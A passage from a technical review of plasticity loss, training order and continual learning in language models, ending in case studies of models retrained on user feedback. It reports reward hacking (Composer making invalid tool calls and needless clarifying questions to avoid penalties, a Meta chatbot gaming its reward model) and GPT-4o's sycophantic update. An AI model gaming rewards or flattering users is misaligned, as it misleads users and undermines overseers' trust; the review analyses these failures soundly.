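Most of these networks were tiny compared with current language models, so scale might solve the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models read eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, measured how fast the copy learned, and then discarded it.

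All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages before the decline set in. The experimenters fitted a formula for when it begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so scale helps, with diminishing returns. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both predictions go well beyond the sizes tested, and the measured effects were so small that differences between languages often hid them.

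Three small models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages was not the cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined the size of the weights, inactive units and abnormal attention patterns as possible explanations, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

Evidence from a larger model fits this pattern but suggests a different mechanism. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and trained each one further to follow instructions. The version first trained on 3 trillion tokens of general text then did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In their smaller experiments,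 longer initial training made a model more fragile, so that the same change to its weights destroyed more of what it had learned. A fragile model may therefore lose its early learning rather than get stuck in it.

Stronger weight decay in the first stage of training can make later learning easier. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every update, and its usual setting is 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) compared different settings. In five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters, the best setting for later fine-tuning was between 0.3 and 1.0. In four of the groups, it was higher than the setting that gave the best results before fine-tuning, so a developer who judges models at that point may choose one that is harder to adapt. The models that followed the scaling formula used the usual 0.1, and stronger decay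 might delay their decline.

### Resetting an overtrained language model

Developers often train a language model to imitate worked examples before they apply reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 and 32 epochs of imitation in a model with 4 billion parameters. The 32-epoch version started with a slightly higher average benchmark score (10.0 against 9.1), but reinforcement learning added only 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the 2-epoch version. The 32-epoch version gave its preferred answers such high probability that it rarely generated others.

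To repair the overtrained version, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, then restored the original values of a small set of units that contributed most to its overconfidence. This lowered its score from 10.0 to 5.4, but after reinforcement learning it reached 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the version that had never been overtrained. Most of the improvement came from averaging, which alone led to a final score of 17.0. Resetting too many units lowered the final score to 15.6.

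The benefit was smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model that used tools. After reinforcement learning, the repaired version scored 53.9, compared with 53.8 for the moderately trained version and 52.5 for the overtrained one. The method also requires the developer to keep the original weights. Unlike the resets of game-playing agents, it returns the network to an earlier trained state, which still contains most of what the model knows about language.

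### Early narrowing in the answers a model tries

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses on-policy data, which means that the model trains on answers it has just produced. There is often no large buffer of old experience to overfit, but the model's current behavior determines which answers it can learn from.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two maths problems, with a 50% chance of solving the easier one on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving the harder one. It has a 99.6% chance of solving the easier problem at least once, but only a 7.7% chance of solving the harder one at least once. If every attempt at the harder problem fails, there is no correct answer to reward, so training on those attempts can't make correct answers more likely. Training on the easier problem may also change the weights in ways that make the model even less likely to solve the harder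 one.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters during training. The models became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but after about 300 steps they solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training, and the number continued to fall. Two common safeguards, limiting the size of each update and penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, did not prevent this decline. Training only on problems that the model rarely solved increased the number solved within many attempts.

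A model can quickly stop exploring during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps of a single run.

However, this narrowing isn't inevitable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy. But keeping entropy up isn't a complete solution. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes experiments in which a method prevented entropy collapse, but performance still levelled off later. Between steps 80 and 200, the models' reasoning settled into rigid templates even though their entropy was too high.

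Several of the researchers who measured the narrowing have since linked it to primacy, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They use the term for the influence of everything a model learned before reinforcement learning began. This is broader than early inputs outweighing later ones of the same kind, and they didn't test whether the first rewards matter more than later ones. In their small image-recognition experiment, a network narrowed if it had earlier been trained on unevenly distributed data, but not if it started from random weights.

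They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on different sets of maths problems for 512 steps. The table gives the percentage of test problems it solved within 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

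Training on hard problems preserved the model's range best, although it improved only slightly on the original model and did worse on Minerva. When this training continued to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems the original could not solve but forgot how to solve easier ones, and its overall result fell. Longer training may therefore weaken an early influence that looks permanent after 512 steps, but at the expense of older abilities.

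*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a different kind of reset for long training runs. A penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself. When progress stalled or scores suddenly dropped, the developers replaced that copy with a more recent one and cleared the optimiser's running record of recent updates. Training became stable again and the model improved further. The reset left the model's weights unchanged, so it loosened the tie to earlier behaviour without erasing what the model had learned.

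## The order of training stages in continual learning and language models

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, happens because all the tasks share the same weights. While a network trains on a second task, each update changes the weights to reduce the error on that task, even if this increases the error on the first. Developers have invented many ways to protect old skills, but if the protection is too strong, the earliest training has the most influence instead of the most recent.

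### Twenty tasks for a robot arm

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off on a simulated robot arm in *Continual World*. The arm learns ten tasks in turn, such as hammering, closing a tap and putting an object on a shelf, and then repeats all ten. It practices each task for a million steps each time. Each task has its own output layer, but they share the rest of the network.

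The table shows the success rate over all tasks at the end of the run. Forgetting is the average drop in success on a task after its training ends. Forward transfer is positive if the arm learns a task faster than a fresh network would, and negative if it learns more slowly.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 penalty | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
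| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Plain fine-tuning trains on each task with no protection for the others. Its final score of 0.05 is what the arm would get if it could do only one task in twenty, which is an extreme form of recency. The L2 penalty pulls every weight back towards its old value with equal force. This almost eliminates forgetting, but the arm learns new tasks far more slowly than a network with no experience.

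Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects some weights more than others. During training on a new task, it minimises

error on the new task + λ × Σ F_k (w_k − w_k,old)²

Here w_k is a weight, w_k,old is its value at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_k is the importance of the weight, which EWC estimates from how much a small change in the weight would alter the network's output on the old task. The robot's network outputs an average movement and a spread around it, so a weight is important if a small change in it shifts either by a lot relative to the spread. The penalty is small for a weight that barely affected the old behaviour, so that weight can change almost freely.

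A network with a single weight shows how this penalty can produce primacy. Suppose the error on the first task is w² and the error on the second is (w − 1)², so that the best values are 0 and 1. After learning the first task, the network minimises (w − 1)² + λF × w², and the solution is

w = 1 / (1 + λF)

With no penalty, the weight goes to 1 and the first task has no influence. With λF = 1, the weight settles at 0.5, halfway between the two tasks' optimal values, and with λF = 9 it moves only to 0.1. If importance adds up from task to task, λF = 1 gives the running average, in which every task counts equally. With λF = 9, the first of twenty tasks still has 68% of the total influence at the end, and the twentieth has 0.6%. Whether the network shows recency or primacy therefore depends on λ, which the developer chooses.

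In the robot tests, EWC kept the old skills but slowed later learning. Some of the slow learning occurred because the agents emptied their replay buffers and explored at random whenever the task changed, even if the next task was the same one. In a separate test of repeated tasks, keeping the buffer raised average forward transfer from 0.38 to 0.58. But agents trained with plain fine-tuning also emptied their buffers, so this can't explain why EWC had lower forward transfer than fine-tuning.

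PackNet avoids most of the trade-off by giving each task its own share of the weights and then freezing that share. However, it must be given the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task each time it acts. A system that learns from use will often have neither. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried a different task order and a sequence of 30 tasks, and report that neither changed their findings about the methods.

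### How much reordering changes

A method can keep its overall advantage even when the amount it forgets depends on the order of its training tasks. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, measured this variation in networks that classified images of stripes. Swapping the second and third tasks in 21 sets of three changed average forgetting by 0.11 and average accuracy by 0.06. In sequences of six tasks, changing the order affected both measures significantly more than changing only the random seed.

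They calculated the distance between every pair of tasks and compared the shortest route through all the tasks with the longest. Forgetting was 0.056 lower on the longest route, although they had expected a network to forget least if it moved in small steps between similar tasks.

Developers rarely know the true distances between tasks, so Bell and Lawrence also tried a measure that needs only a trained network for each task. It estimates how sharply the error on the old task curves in the direction that training on the new task would first move the weights. The longest route by this measure also led to less forgetting than the shortest on all four datasets, with differences between 0.035 and 0.105. The longest route reliably beat a random order only on handwritten digits, so a developer who would otherwise shuffle the tasks may gain little from planning a route.

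### Why the most typical task should come last

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, offer an explanation based on a linear network, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. In their model, a few hidden factors s generate both the inputs, x = As, and the correct answers, y = Bs. Each task has its own A and B. Training on a new task changes the weights to

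W_new = W_old (I − UUᵀ) + BA⁺

The matrix UUᵀ picks out the input directions that the new task uses, and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Training replaces the network's old response in those directions with the new task's answers and leaves its response in all other directions unchanged. The damage to an old task therefore depends on how much its inputs overlap with those of later tasks.

Li and Hiratani derive a formula for the average final error based on the similarities between tasks, for networks with many more inputs than hidden factors. The formula treats values above the diagonal of the task similarity table differently from those below it, so the error depends on the order of the tasks.

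Their formula can be followed by hand in a small case. Suppose the correct output on three tasks, A, B and C, is always 1. B has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.2, which makes B the most typical task. The network starts with an output of 0 on everything. Correcting its output on one task changes its output on another by the same amount times their similarity. If it learns A, then C, then B, its outputs are:

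| | Output on A | Output on C | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After C | 1.16 | 1 | 1.08 |
| After B | 1.112 | 0.952 | 1 |

The final squared errors add up to 0.015 when B comes last, 0.19 when it comes first, and 0.24 when it comes between A and C. The order of A and C doesn't affect these totals, because the two are interchangeable.

B does best when it comes last, because the network has already learned nearly all of it from A and C and needs only a small correction. If B comes first, the later corrections for A and C both push the output on B too high, and that output ends at 1.43. The worst order is the one in which consecutive stages are most similar.

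These results illustrate the two rules that Li and Hiratani propose. The first is to start with the least typical tasks and finish with the most typical. The second is to put dissimilar tasks next to each other, which agrees with Bell and Lawrence's results on the longest routes. In simulations with seven tasks, the first rule failed when the tasks had only a little in common on average, and the second rule needs a sufficiently long sequence. Both rules also improved results in nonlinear networks that learned to classify photographs and pictures of clothing.

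An earlier linear theory gives similar advice and shows that it follows from recent tasks counting more. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023), each task moves the weights, on average, a fraction n/p of the way towards that task's ideal values, where n is the number of training examples per task and p is the number of weights. This is the simple learner with a fixed step, which is 0.1 with 100 examples and 1,000 weights. The last task counts most, so it is best to end with a typical task, because the weights that suit it also roughly suit the others.

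These rules require samples of all the tasks beforehand, and a deployed system can't control which users arrive first. But it can sometimes delay an update, and Li and Hiratani suggest postponing a task that arrives at a bad moment.

### Rankings of methods under 24 task orders

If results vary this much with order, a developer might choose the wrong method because of the order in which a benchmark happens to present its tasks. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, using software that predicts where nearby road users are heading. They trained it on four kinds of road layout in all 24 possible orders with four methods, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 288 runs. One method was plain fine-tuning, and the other three also stored up to 2,000 old examples.

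Task order explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in two common measures, the error on each task immediately after learning it and backward transfer (the later change in that error). Almost all of this effect came from the choice of first task. The smallest task, merging in urban traffic, had only 5,378 recorded trajectories, while each of the others had at least 50,905. When it came first, predictions at the end of that stage missed by 21.5 metres on average, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other tasks when they came first.

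This bad start did not last, and by the end of training the error on urban merging was about 1 metre wherever the task had come in the sequence. The runs that began with urban merging even had the lowest average final error over all four tasks, at 1.28 metres against about 1.5 for the rest. The first task therefore had a large effect on the benchmark's scores but did no lasting harm, so the result is not a case of primacy or lock-in.

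The rankings were unstable across task orders, but mostly because of noise. Two orders that differed only in their last two tasks gave exactly opposite rankings of the four methods by error immediately after learning. Both orders began with urban merging, and the rankings largely reflected random differences in that first stage. On the two common measures, the best method's lead exceeded the variation between identical runs in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders. The ranking by final error was largely stable across orders. The lead was clear in 16 or 17 of them, and the best method was always SyReM, one of the three methods with a memory.

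Backward transfer was also misleading because a very poor initial result on the first task made later improvement look large. After each later stage of a four-task run, the measure compares performance on the first task with that initial result, which therefore gets 11/18 of the weight. Runs that began with urban merging improved by an average of 12.2 metres on this measure, while the others changed by about half a metre or less.

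### The last data before instruction tuning

Language models also learn in stages. Pretraining on general text comes first, then fine-tuning on worked examples of instructions and answers, and then often training on preferences or rewards. Most of the evidence on the order of these stages suggests that later stages have more influence on the model's final behaviour.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the end of pretraining. They started with a version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, using a different source for each copy. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All six copies then received identical fine-tuning, which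 included examples of refusing harmful requests.

After this fine-tuning, the safety copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web copy 89.5%. The two were also closely matched on general ability and following instructions. In the next stage, both copies trained on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness, using direct preference optimization. On average over three benchmarks, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

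The same happened when the copies were trained with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which, like the earlier training, had nothing to do with safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

The position of the safety text made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on 500 million tokens each of safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. After preference training, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first. Training on an equal amount of ordinary text afterwards was thus enough to remove the protection, which is a recency effect within pretraining and counts against lock-in.

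However, the protection survived the fine-tuning that followed, so data from one stage can influence how a model responds to a later stage of a different kind. The protection was also invisible until then, so a developer who compared the two copies just beforehand would have had no reason to expect the fine-tuning to affect them differently.

It isn't clear what the safety text changed. Preference training moved the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, so the safety copy's weights were not simply harder to change. Explicit refusals in the text don't seem to be the reason either. Another copy was trained on discussions of how AI systems should behave, which contained more refusal language than the safety text, but it gained no consistent protection. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse and was not better at recognising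 harm.

The effect may be negligible in models trained on a normal amount of text. The protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens amounted to about 1% of earlier training. It fell to 3.0 points at 0.1%, which was within the noise, and to about 0.5 points for a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. That model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after preference training even without the safety text, so there was less loss to prevent. But the effect also weakened when the original 49-billion-token model was given less of the final text. It was still clear with 50 million tokens and almost gone with 5 million.

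### Sorting the pretraining data

Order might still matter across all of pretraining. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted. They sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs, from the lowest score to the highest.

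Only a few grammatical skills changed much. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points on questions where the question word stands for the object of a verb, and by 4 to 5 points on causative verbs. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by age of learning had no consistent effect on any of the grammar tests.

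Elgaar and Amiri suggest that verb variety helped because the models were trained on varied sentences early. But their sorting put the text with the most varied verbs last, so recency would explain the gain at least as well. When they reversed the order in a small model, much of the overall accuracy advantage disappeared, which shows that the direction of the sort matters but not why. Sorting also changed the mix of sources over time. The frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code near the beginning and more general web text near the end, so verb variety and word frequency may not be what mattered.

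The gain on questions was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters. Late in training on shuffled text, the small models' error began to rise again as the structure of their output layers deteriorated. The sorted orders reduced this problem. The differences in stability were much smaller in the larger models, including a pair with a billion parameters. These order effects give little support to the idea that a large model's first data have special influence.

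### Traces of training order

A model may retain a record of when it learned something even if the order has no visible effect on its answers. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing their names with random strings of letters. They trained the model in six stages, each on facts about different people. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it read a question about each name.

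The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, distinguished first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy. It worked on names it had not been trained on.

This record mainly tracks recency. When the model trained again on an earlier group, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. More training on a group also moved it in that direction. But recency doesn't explain everything. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the model had seen the first and last groups equally recently, yet the probe could still separate them with about 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

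The lasting trace resembles lock-in because it persists through much training that gives the model no reason to keep it. But a probe measures what can be read from the activations, and the model may not use that information when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can use it after special training. They trained a model to name which of two stages had taught it about a person, and it was right about 80% of the time for names left out of that training. They did not find that models do this unprompted.

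To test influence, researchers would train the model on contradictory facts about the same person at different stages and record which one it repeats. The six groups contained no contradictions, so the trace can't show whether the model would repeat the earlier fact or the later one.

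## Cursor and ChatGPT: models retrained on users' reactions

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers chose the data and their order. When a company retrains a model on its users' reactions, the users supply much of the data, and each version of the model affects what they react to next.

### Five hours from one version to the next

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described an unusually fast loop of this kind, in which the code-editor company Cursor used reinforcement learning to update its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its code-completion tool. Jackson and colleagues call it highly effective there but give no figures.

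Each cycle starts with a version of Composer that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it and converts their responses into rewards. The signals include whether a user kept an edit and whether the next message was a complaint, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. It runs a set of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and replaces the old version if the new one isn't significantly worse.

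Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer running the code is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions, and learning from real users removes the need to simulate that person.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. They suggest that the training helped, but they don't show whether the model would have developed differently with different early users.

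### Where old users' influence goes

Cursor tries to train each version on users' reactions to that same version, so that the data is on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Reactions to an old version therefore drop out of training within hours. After that, they can affect Composer only through the weights that later updates start from and through the behaviors the model no longer produces.

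The influence on the weights should fade if later users want something else, as it does for the simple learner with a fixed step. With a step of 2% and an update every five hours, an original habit would have only about 5% of the total weight after 30 days.

An influence on what the model tries is harder to reverse, because users can't react to behaviour they never see. Heavy traffic offers some protection. If Composer handled a million requests per cycle, a behaviour it chose once in 10,000 requests would still appear about 100 times. One it chose once in 100 million would appear about once every three weeks, far too rarely to learn from when the rewards are noisy.

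Smaller groups of users would offer less protection. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If a company's programmers made 2,000 requests per cycle, the once-in-10,000 behaviour would appear about once a day. The first few employees to adopt the tool would also supply most of the early reactions.

Other systems keep their old data when they retrain. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020) describes a text game in which players talk to a model. The developers added 50,982 examples from players to the training data after the first deployment and another 180,010 after the second. The first batch's share of the player data thus fell from 100% to 22%, but it stayed in use. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people rate an agent with positive and negative buttons as it works, and after every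 round the researchers train it on all the feedback collected so far.

A new generation of a model can also lose what users taught the previous one. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Cursor restarted training from Kimi K2.5, it lost the changes that Composer 2's users had made to the weights, although it could still reuse its improved reward rules. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, published by deeplearning.ai, reports that the company is also training new models from scratch. By November 2026 the models menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but not Composer, so the five-hour loop may no longer run in the form described in March.

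### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands that let Composer read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then earned no bad reward.

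Discarding examples with broken calls could make such calls more likely, even though they earned no reward. Training made valid calls that ended in failure less likely but didn't penalize broken ones. Since the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, some of the probability taken from valid calls could go to broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

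In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to spot, because such questions are often desirable. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. The model then maximises its expected reward by asking a question whenever its chance of making a good edit is below one half, even if the request is clear.

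According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask questions from ever reversing, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. More user data would probably not have solved the problem, because the faulty reward would have applied to that data too.

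Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating with real users than in a simulation, where cheating earns it a higher score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This argument is reasonable for code, which users can run and then keep or delete, but weaker for conversation, where people may reward an answer because it flatters them.

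### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had given it several major updates before April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that month that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

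OpenAI updates such models by combining several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

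A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.66. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70.

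OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the same reactions that skewed the training could also skew the trial's results.

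OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen problems and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

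The episode is evidence of fast drift but not of primacy, because the change came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch and a single update altered behaviour that earlier updates had shaped. The change was also not locked in, at least for a company that had kept the previous version. It is unclear whether more user feedback would have corrected the model without a rollback, since user feedback had helped cause the problem.

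Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay went wrong even faster in March 2016, but the company disclosed too little to show how it learned. Tay's website said it got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay first parroted users and later generated such messages itself. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", but the BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that the company did not explain the precise vulnerability. A program can repeat users' words without learning anything, and Tay's other posts could have come from changed weights, stored text or the conversation in progress. Tay therefore shows what hostile users can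 do to a chatbot, but not that its first users had more lasting influence than later ones would have had.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has published a much fuller record of a loop that ran for over a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. Seven of those eight increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests.

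Meta trains each of these models from Llama 3.1 70B, an existing Meta model, using recent conversations along with safety and general-purpose data. The weights don't carry over from one version to the next, so the influence of the chatbot's early users can't grow through them, as it can with Composer. Early users can influence later versions only through the data or through decisions by Meta's staff.

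One version's style can still reach a later version through the training conversations, even if the later version doesn't inherit its weights. The training prompts include earlier turns, and language models tend to imitate the style of what came before. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not directly affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Developers can prevent this spread by cleaning the conversations before training, as Meta now does.

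Recent conversations were also more useful than old ones. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier models' conversations. The first copy had 10.6% more engagement among active users. This supports Cursor's preference for fresh data, although it doesn't measure how long the data's influence lasted.

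The reward models allow a more direct comparison of old and new data. A reward model predicts which of two responses human annotators will prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. Meta trained each new reward model on all the judgements collected so far. The table shows how often each model's predictions matched annotators' judgements of existing conversations, where guessing would give 50%.

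| Judgements used in training | September 2024 test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Up to November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Up to December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The final reward model performed about equally well on all four batches, so it shows neither primacy nor recency. The September model would have performed poorly by December, so there is good reason to keep collecting judgements. Nie and colleagues say the old and new data were compatible because annotators received consistent instructions. The result might not have held if people's preferences had reversed.

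The twelfth version was the clearest failure. A reward model trained on user conversations rated the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score higher on one reward model without becoming more engaging to people. It also used far more emojis than most earlier versions.

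In response, Nie and colleagues aimed to keep such win rates below 65% and changed the data and the annotators' guidelines. Engagement gains returned in the next three versions, and emoji use fell. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but it was Meta's staff who noticed the faults and changed the training.

They also found several reasons not to use thumbs-up reactions directly as a reward. People tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. Users also often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. This biases the reward against asking questions, the opposite of Composer's problem.

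### Learning from conversations and past games

Researchers have developed ways to learn from what users write, without any buttons. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message to judge the model's last answer. For each token in the answer, they calculate

signal = log(probability after seeing the user's next message / probability before seeing it)

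Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of a word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word there. If the next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models to learn from users' reactions in 14,000 real conversations with older models. One model with 4 billion parameters improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval, a test that compares its answers with another model's. When they instead trained it to imitate the older models' answers, its score fell to 18.9%.

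They also ran a small test for lock-in. A simulated user preferred one style, such as short and casual answers, for 250 interactions and then switched to the opposite. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another test, a larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

This is the most direct evidence here against lock-in, but a simulated user who clearly states the opposite preference is an easy case. Real users may accept a habit or leave, and 250 interactions are very few compared with a commercial product's traffic.

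*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* presents two other ways to train on users' conversations. One rewrites unsatisfactory answers according to the user's follow-up message. The other uses a person's long-term history to predict which answers that person would prefer. Both outperformed strong baselines at personalisation and following instructions.

Learning can also continue over several rounds without any rewards. In the Microsoft Research project *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on two text-based puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. The model plays, reads the records of its games one at a time, and adds general lessons to a list. A copy of the model that can see the list then acts as a teacher, and training changes the original model's weights until it plays similarly without the list. The improved model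 then plays new games to start the next round.

In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, a model with 1.7 billion parameters initially succeeded 7.3% of the time. Its success rate was 23.8% with its list of lessons, and 31.1% after training, without the list. Lessons from a larger model raised the rate to only 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies beyond the smaller model's abilities. The success rate kept rising in later rounds, and by the third the model's answers were about 30% shorter.

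The lists could give early lessons an advantage. The model adds each new lesson to the end and can't revise earlier ones, so a mistaken early lesson stays. Text beyond a length limit is lost, and if it is cut from the end, the newest lessons go first. Dong and colleagues made ten lists with different random seeds, which should reduce the effect of chance in any one list. They did not test whether the order of the games affected the result, and no real users took part.

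### The missing comparison

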